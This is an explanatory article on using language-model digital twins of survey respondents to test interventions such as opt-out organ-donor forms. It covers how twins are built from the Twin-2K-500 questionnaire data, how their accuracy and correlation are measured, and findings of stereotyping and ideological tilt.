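# Testing interventions on language-model digital twins of survey respondents

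## Simulated respondents, nudges and the idea of testing one on the other

A digital twin of a survey respondent is a language model that uses a record of one person's earlier answers to answer new questions as that person would. A language model is a program, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it is given. To make a twin, researchers put the person's record and a new question into the model's input (the "prompt") and instruct the model to reply as that person. Social scientists began publishing work on such twins in 2024, and polling and market research companies now sell access to them.

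Digital twins are attractive partly because they can take part in experiments. A government agency that wants to know whether a redesigned form will get more people to register as organ donors could in principle test it on a few thousand twins in an afternoon, either before testing it on people or instead of doing so.

### Experiments on nudges

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without changing the options or the incentives. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the idea in their 2008 book *Nudge*. The standard example is the default, the option a person ends up with by doing nothing. An opt-in donor form registers people only if they tick a box, while an opt-out form registers them unless they tick one. Both forms offer the same two options, and leaving the default takes one tick on either, but people tend to stay with the default, so the opt-out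 form usually produces more donors.

To find out how many more, a researcher runs a randomized experiment. She randomly assigns participants to a control group, which gets the opt-in form, or a treatment group, which gets the opt-out form. Random assignment should make the two groups alike on average in age, politics, generosity and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the form is responsible. The treatment effect is the difference in average response between the two groups. If 42 percent of the control group and 60 percent of the treatment group end up as donors, the effect is 18 percentage points. Treatments can also be things other than nudges. Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, describes typical treatments as a text to read, a short video or a game on a topic such as vaccines, after which the researcher asks both groups for their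 opinions.

A little notation helps with what comes later. Write $Y_i(1)$ for the answer person $i$ would give with the intervention and $Y_i(0)$ for the answer she would give without it. The effect on her is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, and the average effect over $n$ people is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\right].$$

Each person in the donor experiment fills in only one form, so the researcher observes only one of the two terms for that person. This is a between-subjects design, which compares different people and can estimate $\tau$ but not the effect on any one person. In a within-subject design, every participant goes through both conditions and the researcher compares each person's two responses. This removes differences between people from the comparison and usually means the study needs fewer participants. But someone who has just filled in the opt-in form will recognize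 the opt-out form. They may guess what the study is about or just repeat their first answer, and a default probably works best on people who are not thinking about it. For many nudges, then, researchers would like to run a within-subject experiment but can't.

### From generic personas to twins

Simulated survey respondents came slightly before digital twins. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) used data from real participants in large US surveys, including the American National Election Studies, and turned each participant's demographic answers into a short first-person backstory. One begins "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican" and then gives race, sex, income and age. In one study, the backstory stopped where the respondent would list four words for the supporters of a political party, and GPT-3, then a leading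 language model, filled in the words. The researchers called these simulated respondents a silicon sample.

The procedure has a simple statistical logic. Let $B$ be a backstory and $V$ a vote. Then

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B).$$

The model estimates how people with a given background vote, $P(V \mid B)$, and the survey measures how common that background is, $P(B)$. The internet text that trained the model does not come from a balanced cross-section of voters, and the survey's $P(B)$ corrects for that. If the model gets $P(V \mid B)$ right, the population estimate is right too.

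Argyle and colleagues made one silicon subject for each human participant but claimed a match only for groups. They wrote that their approach "does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual." The model cannot distinguish between two participants with the same backstory.

The next year, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) extended the approach from surveys to economic experiments. It proposed that economists use a language model the way they use *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory, by giving it money, information and preferences, putting it in a situation and seeing what it does. In one experiment in the 2026 revision, the model rates how fair it is for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 after a snowstorm. It answers as one of six political types, from socialist to libertarian,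 and the experiment collects 100 answers for each type at each of four new prices, or 2,400 in total. Another experiment is similar to a nudge. The model has to divide a federal budget between car safety and highway safety, and the experiment presents each possible division in turn as the status quo.

All of these respondents are generic personas. The libertarian who rates the $40 shovel is not modeled on a particular person, so there is no individual's own rating to check the simulated one against.

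A digital twin imitates a particular person, so its answers can be compared with that person's own. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk for about two hours with each of 1,052 US adults about their life stories and their views on current issues. They then put each transcript in a prompt and instructed a model to imitate the individual. For comparison, the participants themselves filled in questionnaires, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments with control and treatment conditions. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, published a comparable public dataset, Twin-2K-500, with the answers of 2,058 US adults to some 500 questions each. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited those people back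 for 19 new studies and gave their twins the same studies.

Peng and colleagues explain why moving from personas to twins looked so promising. A language model by itself tends to give much the same answer whichever person it simulates, and giving each twin a different personal record ought to restore the variation between people. Real data about a person ought also to leave the model less to make up.

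The term "digital twin" has a wider use outside survey research. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) defines digital twins as simulation models that predict how a real-world process will evolve in response to interventions. This is more demanding than answering a questionnaire in character, since a model might reproduce a woman's views on religion and taxes and still be wrong about what she does with an opt-out form.

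### Why test interventions on twins

The most obvious reason to simulate respondents is money. Kristina Gligorić, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, puts the price of a four-week survey at $20,000. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (Venkat, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where researchers upload an ordinary survey file and get simulated answers within minutes. It is free for now, and any later charge would be about one cent per simulated respondent, or $10 for a thousand. Pollsters also have trouble getting people to respond. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, estimate that between 0.5 and 2 percent of Americans will respond to a pollster's calls and texts and complete an interview.

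Simulated tests cost almost nothing, so researchers can try far more versions of an intervention than they could afford to test on people. Toubia and colleagues suggest running pilot experiments on simulated samples to find the stimuli with the largest impact. Horton and colleagues add that a simulation can show whether a result depends on the exact wording of a question, and can help a researcher decide how many human participants she will need. They still expect to confirm anything important on people. The human experiment will expose a useless nudge that the twins responded to, but it won't catch a good nudge that they ignored, because that nudge is never tested on people.

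Some interventions are also hard to justify testing on people. A researcher who wants to know whether a false rumor about a vaccine makes parents refuse it has to expose parents to the rumor. Testing the rumor on twins instead harms no one. Peng and colleagues list this among the advantages of simulation, and add that a model does not tire and will answer as often as a researcher likes. Companies have a similar concern about their business. Simile, a start-up that sells simulated people, quotes a vice president of the pharmacy chain CVS Health as saying "we can fail safely in a controlled environment."

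The last reason is that a twin can go through both conditions, which gives a prediction for the missing term in the equation for $\tau$. Researchers send the model the person's record with the opt-in form, then send the same record with the opt-out form in a separate request, and nothing carries over from the first request to the second. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) applies this to two experiments that Peng and colleagues ran, one on organ donation and one on green energy, with 600 participants in each. Every participant saw either the opt-in or the opt-out version, and the model produced a prediction for both. The difference between the two predictions is an estimated effect for each individual, which a between-subjects experiment on people cannot provide. Researchers cannot check that estimate against the person's actual effect, because each person saw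 only one form.

By late 2026 a fair number of firms were selling or testing twins. Simile, which Stanford researchers founded, had raised $100 million, according to Peng and colleagues, and its site carries endorsements from CVS, the drinks company Suntory and the Brazilian bank Itaú. Gallup is testing Simile's method on its own panel. Marlar and Ritter report in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that about 1,000 panel members gave in-depth interviews for this research. Gallup will not use simulated answers for its published population estimates, but it sees a use for them in testing how different groups react to something new before it pays for a full study. YouGov already sells a product, Parallax, that pairs twins of individual panel members with quick surveys of real people as a check. Ipsos is developing twin panels with a Stanford laboratory.

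Courtney Kennedy, the Pew Research Center's vice president of methods and innovation, said in May 2026 that Pew does not use AI to simulate public opinion (*Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy*, 2026). "Polling is fundamentally about humans," she said. In September, Pew published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), which tests how well synthetic surveys made with digital twins estimate public opinion.

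Some academic researchers in this area have commercial ties to it. Horton and his co-authors, for example, disclose a financial interest in Expected Parrot, a company on a list of simulation vendors that Toubia and colleagues compiled in 2025.

### The argument from twins to people

Suppose the agency with the donor form runs its experiment on twins, and the opt-out version raises registrations by 18 points. So far it has learned how a language model responds to the form. Morris and colleagues point out that twins' answers are predictions, not measurements of opinion. The same is true of an effect computed from those answers. To conclude that the form would have the same effect on people, the agency needs roughly the following four premises.

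1. **The twin answers like the person.** This fails if the record leaves out whatever decides the new question, so that the model falls back on what is typical of, say, a sixty-year-old woman with a college degree.
2. **The difference between conditions is the same in twins and in people.** This fails if the opt-out form works on people because they are tired or in a hurry, since a model is neither.
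3. **Both meet the same intervention.** This fails if something goes missing when researchers turn a survey into a prompt, as when a person drags a slider across a screen while the model gets two labels and a range of numbers.
4. **A match found on tested interventions holds for the next one.** This fails if the tested interventions were famous experiments and the model had picked up their published results from its training text.

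The first two premises are easy to confuse. If every twin is somewhat too willing to donate, and equally so under both forms, the first premise is false but the second can still be true. An agency that only has to choose between the two forms could accept that error.

Researchers can check the first three premises directly only where people have taken the same experiment as their twins, and an agency that already has the human result doesn't need the twins for that form. Anyone who uses twins in place of people to test an intervention that no person has yet seen therefore relies on the fourth premise, however well the twins matched people in earlier comparisons. Gallup's list of things to find out includes two ways this premise might fail. Accuracy may fall as questions move away from the topics of the original interviews, and it may fall over time as the world changes and the interview record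 becomes outdated.

The evidence so far is mixed, with simulated answers faithful on some outcomes and distorted on others. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies that also found mixed results.

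## How a twin is built and put through an experiment

Much of the evidence on twins and interventions comes from one panel of Americans and one method of turning their answers into a prompt. The prompt is mostly the person's completed questionnaire, pasted in.

### The panel and its 500 questions

In *Twin-2K-500*, the preprint of their database report, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe four surveys they ran on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The first opened on January 29, 2025, to a sample of Americans balanced by age, sex and ethnicity, and drew 2,509 complete responses. The second and third followed at one-week intervals, and 2,154 people finished all three. Two weeks after opening the third, the researchers invited those people to a fourth, and 2,058 had completed it by early March. They spent an average of 145 minutes on the four surveys and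 earned $37 each. The 18 percent who dropped out have no twins, so the panel leans toward people willing to complete more than two hours of questionnaires. This could matter for an intervention that works mainly on impatient people.

The first three waves contain 500 questions. Of these, 279 come from 19 published personality tests, on traits such as extraversion, anxiety, empathy and trouble with spending money. Another 85 test reasoning and knowledge, 14 cover demographics, and 34 measure economic preferences, for example by asking how much of a sum of money the participant would pass on to someone else. The other 88 are 48 questions from 16 classic experiments in behavioral economics and 40 purchase decisions, such as whether the participant would buy a particular laundry detergent at $5.98.

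In wave 4, participants answered those last 88 questions again, each in the same experimental condition as before. This repeat measured how consistent people are. On average, the second answers reproduced the first with an accuracy of 81.72 percent, which gives a human benchmark for the twins. Accuracy here is one minus the gap between two answers as a share of the scale. For their first tests, Toubia and colleagues kept these 88 answers out of the profile and had the twins predict them from the other 412. Peng and colleagues didn't need to hold anything back, because their 19 studies used new questions. Their profiles contain all 500 answers, and they used the wave 4 answer where a person had answered twice.

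### From answers to a prompt

The full profile lists each question in the questionnaire, its options and the person's choice. It runs to about 128,000 characters, or roughly 30,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads). Peng and colleagues also made a summary of about 13,000 characters. It replaces the 44 answers of one personality test with five scores and their percentiles, so a person's answers on extraversion become "2.125 (26th percentile)." The summary omits the classic experiments and the purchase decisions. For comparison, they made two shorter profiles. One is just the 14 demographic questions from the start of the full profile. The other is an empty placeholder, identical for everyone, which shows what the base model answers when it has no information about the person.

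An instruction above the profile tells the model to answer the new survey as the person described, to "remain consistent with the persona's previous answers," and to simulate responses "while accounting for human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases." The prompt that Toubia and colleagues used earlier included the request for consistency but not the one about human limitations. With that earlier prompt, 98.8 percent of twins correctly answered that 54 African countries belong to the United Nations, in an experiment meant to show that people's guesses drift toward a number they have just seen. Adding the request about human limitations did not fix the problem, as twins in the mega-study also tended to know the answers to factual questions that people got wrong.

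The new survey follows the profile in the prompt. The researchers took the survey as each person had completed it, converted it to text and replaced every answer with the word "Masked." The text includes the consent form, so the twin also has to agree to take part. The prompt ends with a form for the model to complete in JSON, a plain-text format with labeled fields that a computer program can read. For each question, the model enters the number and text of the option it chooses.

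The model receives the whole survey at once, whereas a person usually sees it page by page. This probably makes little difference in an experiment with two questions, but it could matter in a study whose last question reveals what the first was about.

### One participant and her twin

Ruth, an imagined participant, is a 58-year-old retired nurse in Ohio. Her profile records that she lives in the Midwest, is aged 50–64 and is retired. The questionnaire has no question about current or past occupation, so the word "nurse" appears only if she wrote it herself, perhaps in the three open-ended answers where participants describe the person they want to be, ought to be and are. None of the tests in the battery is about organ donation.

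In spring 2025, Ruth accepts an invitation to the default study, which Peng and colleagues ran with 600 people. It asks about organ donation and choosing an energy supplier, in an order that varies from person to person. On the donation question, Ruth is randomly assigned to the opt-out condition. She reads that she is a donor by default and can change that, and she chooses to stay a donor.

The researchers then assemble the prompt for her twin. It contains the instruction, Ruth's 128,000 characters, the two questions in the wording and order she saw, and the blank form. Her choice is not in it. For the donation question, with simplified option text, the model might return this:

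```json
{
  "Q1": {
    "Question Type": "Single Choice",
    "Answers": {
      "SelectedByPosition": 1,
      "SelectedText": "Stay an organ donor"
    }
  }
}
```

A program checks that the model has answered every question and that each answer is within the permitted range. If an answer is missing or out of range, the program sends the request again. Otherwise it records "donor" for the twin, next to Ruth's own answer.

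Once the researchers have repeated these steps for the other 599 people, they can compute the twins' treatment effect just as they do for people. Each twin gets the condition its person got. Running every twin through both conditions would also have been easy, but with matching, if chance put more generous people in the opt-out group, it put their twins there too, so the imbalance doesn't by itself make the two samples differ. The researchers recorded each person's choice and decision time, but only the choice of each twin.

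Venkat and colleagues, who built the ExploraTwin website, reran this experiment in August 2026 and counted tokens. Each twin required about 37,400 input tokens, nearly all of them from the twin's profile, and gpt-4o-mini returned 132 output tokens.

Venkat and colleagues also ran all 19 studies through their website, with 300 twins per study and gpt-5-mini as the base model. Of 197,000 requested answers, 274 broke the survey's rules by skipping a required question or falling outside the allowed range. Almost all of these came from two studies. In one, roughly 50 of the 300 twins misaligned their answers to a sequence of four questions, entering a number meant for a later question into an earlier one with only two options. Repairs fixed all but one of the 274, though the model may have seen later parts of the survey before giving a repaired answer. This shows that the pipeline can administer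 a wide range of surveys and get usable answers back, but Venkat and colleagues did not check whether those answers matched the human respondents' answers.

### Other ways to build a twin

Toubia and colleagues tried a dozen ways of building a twin, including pasting in the whole questionnaire, and tested them on the 88 held-out questions. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, to 0 unless the table notes otherwise. They also tried OpenAI's "Predicted Output" feature as a cheaper way to get structured answers.

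| Profile and method | Base model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| JSON, with Predicted Output | GPT-4.1 | 71.92% |
| Text | GPT-4.1 mini | 71.72% |
| Text, temperature 0.7 | GPT-4.1 mini | 71.24% |
| JSON | GPT-4.1 | 71.05% |
| JSON | GPT-4.1 mini | 70.48% |
| Text, model repeats each question before answering | GPT-4.1 mini | 70.45% |
| Text, with instructions to reason | GPT-4.1 mini | 70.39% |
| Fine-tuning on 500 people | GPT-4.1 mini | 69.61% |
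| Text | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.40% |
| JSON, with Predicted Output | GPT-4.1 mini | 69.00% |
| Summary | GPT-4.1 mini | 68.02% |
| Summary plus JSON | GPT-4.1 mini | 67.88% |
| *Random guessing* | – | 59.17% |
| *The same people, two to four weeks later* | – | 81.72% |

The best and worst methods differ by four points, and the ranking within that range doesn't look reliable. Predicted Output raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by about a point but lowered GPT-4.1 mini's by about a point and a half. Adding a summary to the JSON profile made the twins less accurate, although it removed no information. Toubia and colleagues conclude only that accuracy "falls within a similar range across approaches."

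Another limitation of the score is that it measures only how close individual answers come to the respondents' own. A method could gain a point without changing how the twins react to an opt-out form, and that reaction is what a researcher testing a nudge most wants to know. Nearly all later comparisons of methods for building twins share this limitation.

#### Interviews

The main alternative to building a twin from a questionnaire is to build it from a long interview. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that the transcripts of Park and colleagues' two-hour interviews run to about 6,500 words per person. It also gives the twins' scores on the General Social Survey, a long-running US questionnaire, relative to people's own consistency over two weeks. Twins built from interviews scored 0.83, those built from demographics alone scored 0.74, and those built from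 interviews plus survey answers scored 0.86. The interview twins' scores look better than any in the table, but they come from different questions. The interview data are also not public, as Peng and colleagues point out, so outsiders can't tell how much the interviews had already covered the topics of the test.

Some researchers now combine the two kinds of record. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) describes twins whose profiles contain an interview transcript, demographics and personality scales. The twins responded to six marketing tasks, including mailers and commercials.

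#### Long records, summaries and selected answers

Studies disagree on whether a summary can replace the full record. In the table above, the summary scored almost four points lower. In the mega-study, the short summary performed about as well as the full profile with a tenth of the tokens. Kinzinger and Hartmann ran the most systematic comparison, on 500 members of a German household panel, with 183 held-out questions and three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). When the models were given the most information, raw questions and answers beat a written summary for every model, by as much as 9.8 points overall but by at most 2.4 points for Qwen 3. In their example of what a summary loses, a woman chose the lowest of six options, "Does not apply at all," for a statement about getting annoyed when others take her attention away. The summary described her as not getting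 annoyed, which would also have fit a milder answer.

In the German data, going from demographics alone to all 728 available questions raised accuracy by 5.2 points on average. It also raised the correlation across people, which measures how well twins reproduce who scores higher than whom, by about 0.22. The best combination reached 78.8 percent accuracy. Peng and colleagues found that the full profile improved accuracy much less. Kinzinger and Hartmann think the German questions reveal more about individuals than personality scales do. A simpler reason may be that they drew the held-out questions at random from the same survey as the profile, so the profile often contains answers closely related to a held-out question about someone's job or household, whereas the mega-study asked about things like hiring algorithms and luxury sweaters.

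A long record also contains a lot that is irrelevant to the question being asked. The usual solution is retrieval, in which a program searches the record for the entries most relevant to a new question and puts only those in the prompt. Kinzinger and Hartmann did not test retrieval, but they found that giving priority to the questions on which people differ most worked no better than picking questions at random.

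Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, used a method closer to retrieval on the 40 purchase decisions in Twin-2K-500. They had a language model propose which traits might matter, find the relevant answers in each person's record and write rules for using them. The procedure kept seven questions, four about restraint in spending and three about liking distinctive brands. On 30 held-out people and 20 held-out products, these seven answers and the rules predicted 62 to 63 percent of purchase decisions correctly, compared with 56 to 57 percent using the whole transcript. People gave the same answer twice 85 percent of the time. Replacing the small base model, gpt-5.4-nano, with the larger gpt-5.4 while keeping the whole transcript brought no consistent improvement.

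But the procedure learned its rules from 20 people's real answers to the same kind of question, and a researcher testing a nudge nobody has yet seen has no such answers. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, avoid this problem by writing a profile in three fixed parts, on the person's background, way of deciding, and preferences, without using any answers to the target questions. With 100 respondents, the profile scored about 1.2 points higher than the raw transcript. Most of the gain came from the part on preferences and appeared in the purchase decisions, which make up a third of the scored items. When Ye and colleagues gave each of the 17 tasks equal weight, the overall advantage stayed statistically significant on only one of the two models.

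#### Fine-tuning and Centaur

All of these methods change only the prompt, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on new examples. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 panel. Each training example showed the model one person's 500 questions with the answers masked, followed by the same text with the answers filled in. The idea was that a model trained to fill in all of a person's answers would also predict that person's answers in new studies. The fine-tuned model did not significantly outperform the ordinary GPT-4.1, and it was worse at following formatting instructions, so the researchers had to rewrite their prompts for it.

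Centaur is the best-known model trained specifically on human behavior. Its makers fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on some 10 million choices that more than 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Peng and colleagues ran it on all 19 studies, using the short summary because the full profile made it perform worse. Centaur was more accurate than plain Llama but less accurate than GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues suggest this may be because Centaur was trained on single questions, while the mega-study puts a whole survey in one prompt. They add that the 19 studies may differ a lot from the experiments it was trained on, and that it was not trained to use a description of a person. Centaur's makers have since built a larger benchmark, Psych-201. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that, on this benchmark, telling an ordinary chat model to play a given person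 did not improve predictions of individuals.

#### Temperature and the choice of base model

The mega-study's main results come from GPT-4.1 at its default temperature of 0.7. Lowering the temperature to 0 raised accuracy from 0.748 to 0.752 and the average correlation across people from 0.197 to 0.232. These were the highest figures for any setup Peng and colleagues tried, though others tied on accuracy. They also ran the studies on GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, and none significantly outperformed GPT-4.1, so more capable models did not produce more faithful twins. The comparison is not exact, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro ran at a temperature of 1, the only setting OpenAI allowed for GPT-5. In the German data, reasoning before answering raised the correlation for two of the three models and left accuracy about the same, but made each prediction between 3 and 21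 times slower.

Most reruns with newer models have not tested how closely the twins match the human answers. Venkat and colleagues, for example, ran five of the 19 studies on gpt-5.6 Luna to measure tokens and cost. Peng and colleagues have published the human answers and their code, so anyone can check a newer model against the same people.

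## Whether a twin answers like its person

A twin's answers can be close to the person's on the scale but fail to rank her correctly among other people, or the reverse. A panel of twins may or may not reproduce a group's average and spread. Peng and colleagues scored their twins in each of these ways on 164 outcomes, each a single measured answer, such as how willing a participant is to share a particular article. They registered the outcomes before running the 19 studies.

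### Four measures

Individual-level accuracy measures closeness. Write $h_i$ for person $i$'s answer, $t_i$ for her twin's answer to the same question, and $R$ for the range of the scale, meaning the highest possible answer minus the lowest. For $n$ people,

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|h_i - t_i|}{R}.$$

On a scale from 1 to 7, the range is 6. If a person answers 5 and her twin answers 6, the gap is one point out of six, so the accuracy is $1 - 1/6$, or 0.833.

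This formula gives generous partial credit. If people's answers were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a program that always answered 0 would score 0.5, and one that always answered 0.5 would score 0.75. So an accuracy of 0.75 is hard to interpret without knowing what an uninformed guess would score on the same questions.

Correlation across people measures, for each question, how well the twins' answers order the people from low to high. It runs from −1 to 1 and ignores constant errors, so it is still perfect if every twin answers exactly one point too high. Peng and colleagues average it over many questions by converting each correlation $r$ to $z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, taking the mean, and converting back. A plain average would be misleading because the correlation scale is compressed near its ends.

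The other two measures compare the twins as a group with the people as a group. The distance between averages is the gap between the two groups' mean answers, divided by the standard deviation of the people's answers (roughly, how far a typical answer lies from the mean). The ratio of spreads is the twins' standard deviation divided by the people's. A ratio below 1 means the twins' answers vary less than the people's.

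Twins' answers can correlate better with people's answers without being more accurate, as in an example from Peng and colleagues. Two people with similar demographics rate how much they feel a lack of control on a scale from 1 to 7. One answers 2 and the other 4. Twins built from demographics alone might both answer 3. Each is one point off, so accuracy is 0.833. The correlation is undefined because the twins' answers don't differ, and the mega-study counts such cases as 0. If full profiles instead lead the twins to answer 3 and 5, each is still one point off and accuracy is still 0.833, but the correlation is 1 because the twins' answers put the two people in the right order.

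The second pair of twins, who answered 3 and 5, also has the right spread, while the first pair, who both answered 3, has none. But the second pair averages 4 instead of 3, the average for both the people and the first pair. The second pair would be better for a company choosing whom to send an offer, and the first would be better for a pollster.

Something similar happened in the study this example comes from. When the researchers replaced demographics-only profiles with full ones, the correlation for the "lack of control" question rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

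### The mega-study's scores

The mega-study's averages over all outcomes, with GPT-4.1 as the base model, are as follows. The random answers are drawn uniformly from the range of each scale.

| Profile | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full (all 500 answers) | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics-only (14 facts) | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Empty | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| *Random answers* | 0.629 | 0.001 |

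The twins matched their person's answers with an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.817 when panel members reproduced their own answers in the earlier retest (on different questions). Most of the twins' accuracy does not depend on information about the person, since GPT-4.1 scored 0.734 with none. Adding the 14 demographic facts raised accuracy by about one percentage point. Adding the remaining 486 answers raised it by another 0.2 points, a difference well within what chance would produce ($p = 0.37$).

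The full profile did raise the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers, from 0.145 to 0.197, and the correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. But it is still low. A correlation of 0.2 on a question means that the twins' answers account for about 4 percent of the variation among people.

The empty profile scored above zero, even though it gives every twin the same profile, because participants in many of the studies saw different versions of a question. The version affects both the model's and the participants' answers, and this alone produces some correlation.

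On the group measures, the twins' average was off by 0.352 standard deviations. The mean of a random sample of $n$ people has an average squared error of $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The twins' squared error is about $0.12\sigma^2$, roughly what a random sample of ten people would give. More twins would not fix this, because the error comes from bias in the model rather than chance, so ten thousand twins would miss by about as much as a few hundred. Using the full profile did not bring the average any closer than using the demographics did.

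The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The full profile increased the variation compared with demographics alone, but not enough to match the people's.

#### How much the record can reveal

These scores could be low because the language model makes poor use of the record, or because the record has little bearing on the new questions. To tell the two apart, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees into one prediction. XGBoost needs some people to take the new study first, so that it can learn how their records relate to their answers and then predict everyone else's. The researchers trained it separately on each of 106 outcomes, with between 50 and 650 participants, and ran the twins at a temperature of 0, their best setting.

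XGBoost needed answers from about 180 participants to match the twins' correlation when it had the full record, and about 225 when it had only demographics. It needed only about 75 to match their accuracy. Even when trained on 650 participants, XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29, so those 500 answers may not contain much more predictive information for any method to use.

I think this is the mega-study's most favorable result for twins. With twins, a researcher who has a new question and no data can rank people about as well as if she had already run the study on 180 of them.

 

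Park and colleagues ran a similar comparison for their interview-based twins, with a similar result. Boosted decision trees trained on 200 participants' answers to a survey question predicted the other participants' answers about as well as the twins did.

### The pull of the base model and of demographics

Peng and colleagues describe a twin in Bayesian terms. The base model supplies a prior, a guess at how anybody would answer, and the person's record should adjust that guess to fit her. In the mega-study, the record adjusted the guess too little. Full-profile twins differed from the people they copied by an average of 0.252 of the scale, but from twins with an empty profile by an average of only 0.175.

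This comparison is a little unfair to the twins because people are inconsistent. In the earlier retest, panel members' second answers were 18 percent of the scale away from their first, so even an excellent twin would not closely match a person's exact answers. A better test may be how far people's answers were from the empty profile's. The empty profile's accuracy of 0.734 implies a gap of 0.266, so people differed from the model's generic answer by about 50 percent more than their twins did. Some of that extra distance is also inconsistency, but the narrow spread of the twins' answers suggests the same pull toward the middle.

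The closest match was between full-profile twins and demographics-only twins, with a gap of 0.132. Peng and colleagues call this stereotyping. Ruth, the imagined retired nurse, gave 500 answers, but her twin would still reply much like one given only her age, region, religion, party and ten other such facts. The extra answers help somewhat, since they raised the correlation, but they don't move the twin very far from the demographic type.

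### People and topics that twins copy badly

To find out whose twins were less accurate, Peng and colleagues computed an accuracy score for each participant, trained a model to predict that score from the demographic answers, and then varied one characteristic at a time while holding the others fixed. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. They suspect that the base model's training text contains less from everyone else.

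Another explanation is that some groups are harder to predict because their own answers change more from one occasion to the next. Park and colleagues could check this because their participants answered everything twice. On the General Social Survey, twins built from demographics were 7.9 percentage points more accurate for the best-predicted ideological group than for the worst. The corresponding gap in people's own consistency was 5.2 points. For education, the gaps were 6.9 and 3.5 points. Differences in people's own consistency therefore probably explain much of the unevenness in accuracy, but not all of it.

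Peng and colleagues also labeled each outcome by its subject and form and regressed the correlations on these labels. Twins ranked people better on questions about personality, conflict, helping others and technology, and on questions with a response scale. They did worse on politics and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable than another, apparently because twins tend to give that answer.

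This regression also showed that correlations were lower when the question varied from participant to participant. This matters for testing interventions because any experiment that randomly assigns people to different versions of a form varies the question in this way.

### Ideological tilt

In most of the errors described so far, the twins stayed too close to a generic answer. The mega-study also found that their answers leaned in particular directions. Besides the 164 outcomes, Peng and colleagues registered 31 broader comparisons, such as whether twins' answers about a policy match people's views on average.

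Compared with the people they copied, twins were more likely to believe that others are fair and can be trusted. They were more willing to pay taxes for better healthcare for everyone and more supportive of government regulation of fees and surcharges. Peng and colleagues call these views "pro-human." Twins were also "pro-technology." They were more accepting of algorithms in hiring, found targeted advertising less intrusive, and reported using Netflix and TikTok less. When the two leanings conflicted, twins favored technology, giving ideas lower creativity ratings because the ideas came from humans.

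The source of the tilt is unclear, but possibilities include the training text, the later stage of training in which human raters reward certain answers, and the standing instructions that a company gives its model. The tilt could mislead researchers in ways that are hard to notice. For example, a hospital that asked twins whether patients would accept an AI system for booking appointments might get a more favorable answer than its patients would give.

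Park and colleagues found almost no partisan tilt in their twins' answers to 92 survey items that track ideology. Twins built only from demographics were 0.03 standard deviations to the left of the participants, and those with the richest records were 0.01 to the right. A model can be neutral between Republicans and Democrats on long-standing survey questions and still give answers that are too favorable to hiring algorithms.

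### Why interview-based twins look better

Park and colleagues' twins have a much better reputation than the mega-study's. The main result in the first version of their paper, from November 2024, was that the twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

The twins, which then ran on GPT-4o, chose the same option as the person 68.85 percent of the time, and people repeated their own choice 81.25 percent of the time. The 85 percent is the first rate divided by the second. The same calculation for the mega-study, 0.748 divided by 0.817, gives 0.92, but such a ratio means little on its own. The two accuracy scores are also calculated differently. Park and colleagues count only exact matches and give no partial credit, which makes their test harder in that respect.

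In another respect the test was easier, because the survey and the interview both asked about work, family, religion and politics. In the 2026 revision, Park and colleagues compared every survey question with every interview question and removed 27 survey questions that had a near-duplicate, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay. On the remaining 150 questions, the GPT-4o twins scored 0.83. The researchers then had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, read 200 of the transcripts. It judged that about one in ten of the remaining questions were answered in the interview and that the answers to roughly another three in ten could be inferred from it. One participant, for instance, had mentioned 17 years on disability, which is enough to tell whether that person has a supervisor at work. The mega-study's questions had no such close matches in the profile.

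It also helps to see how far an uninformed method gets. Giving every participant the most common answer to each question would have been right 59.3 percent of the time. These are the scores from the 2026 revision, with Opus 5.5 as the base model:

| Information about the person | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| Five demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
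| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| *The same people, two weeks later* | 79.5% |

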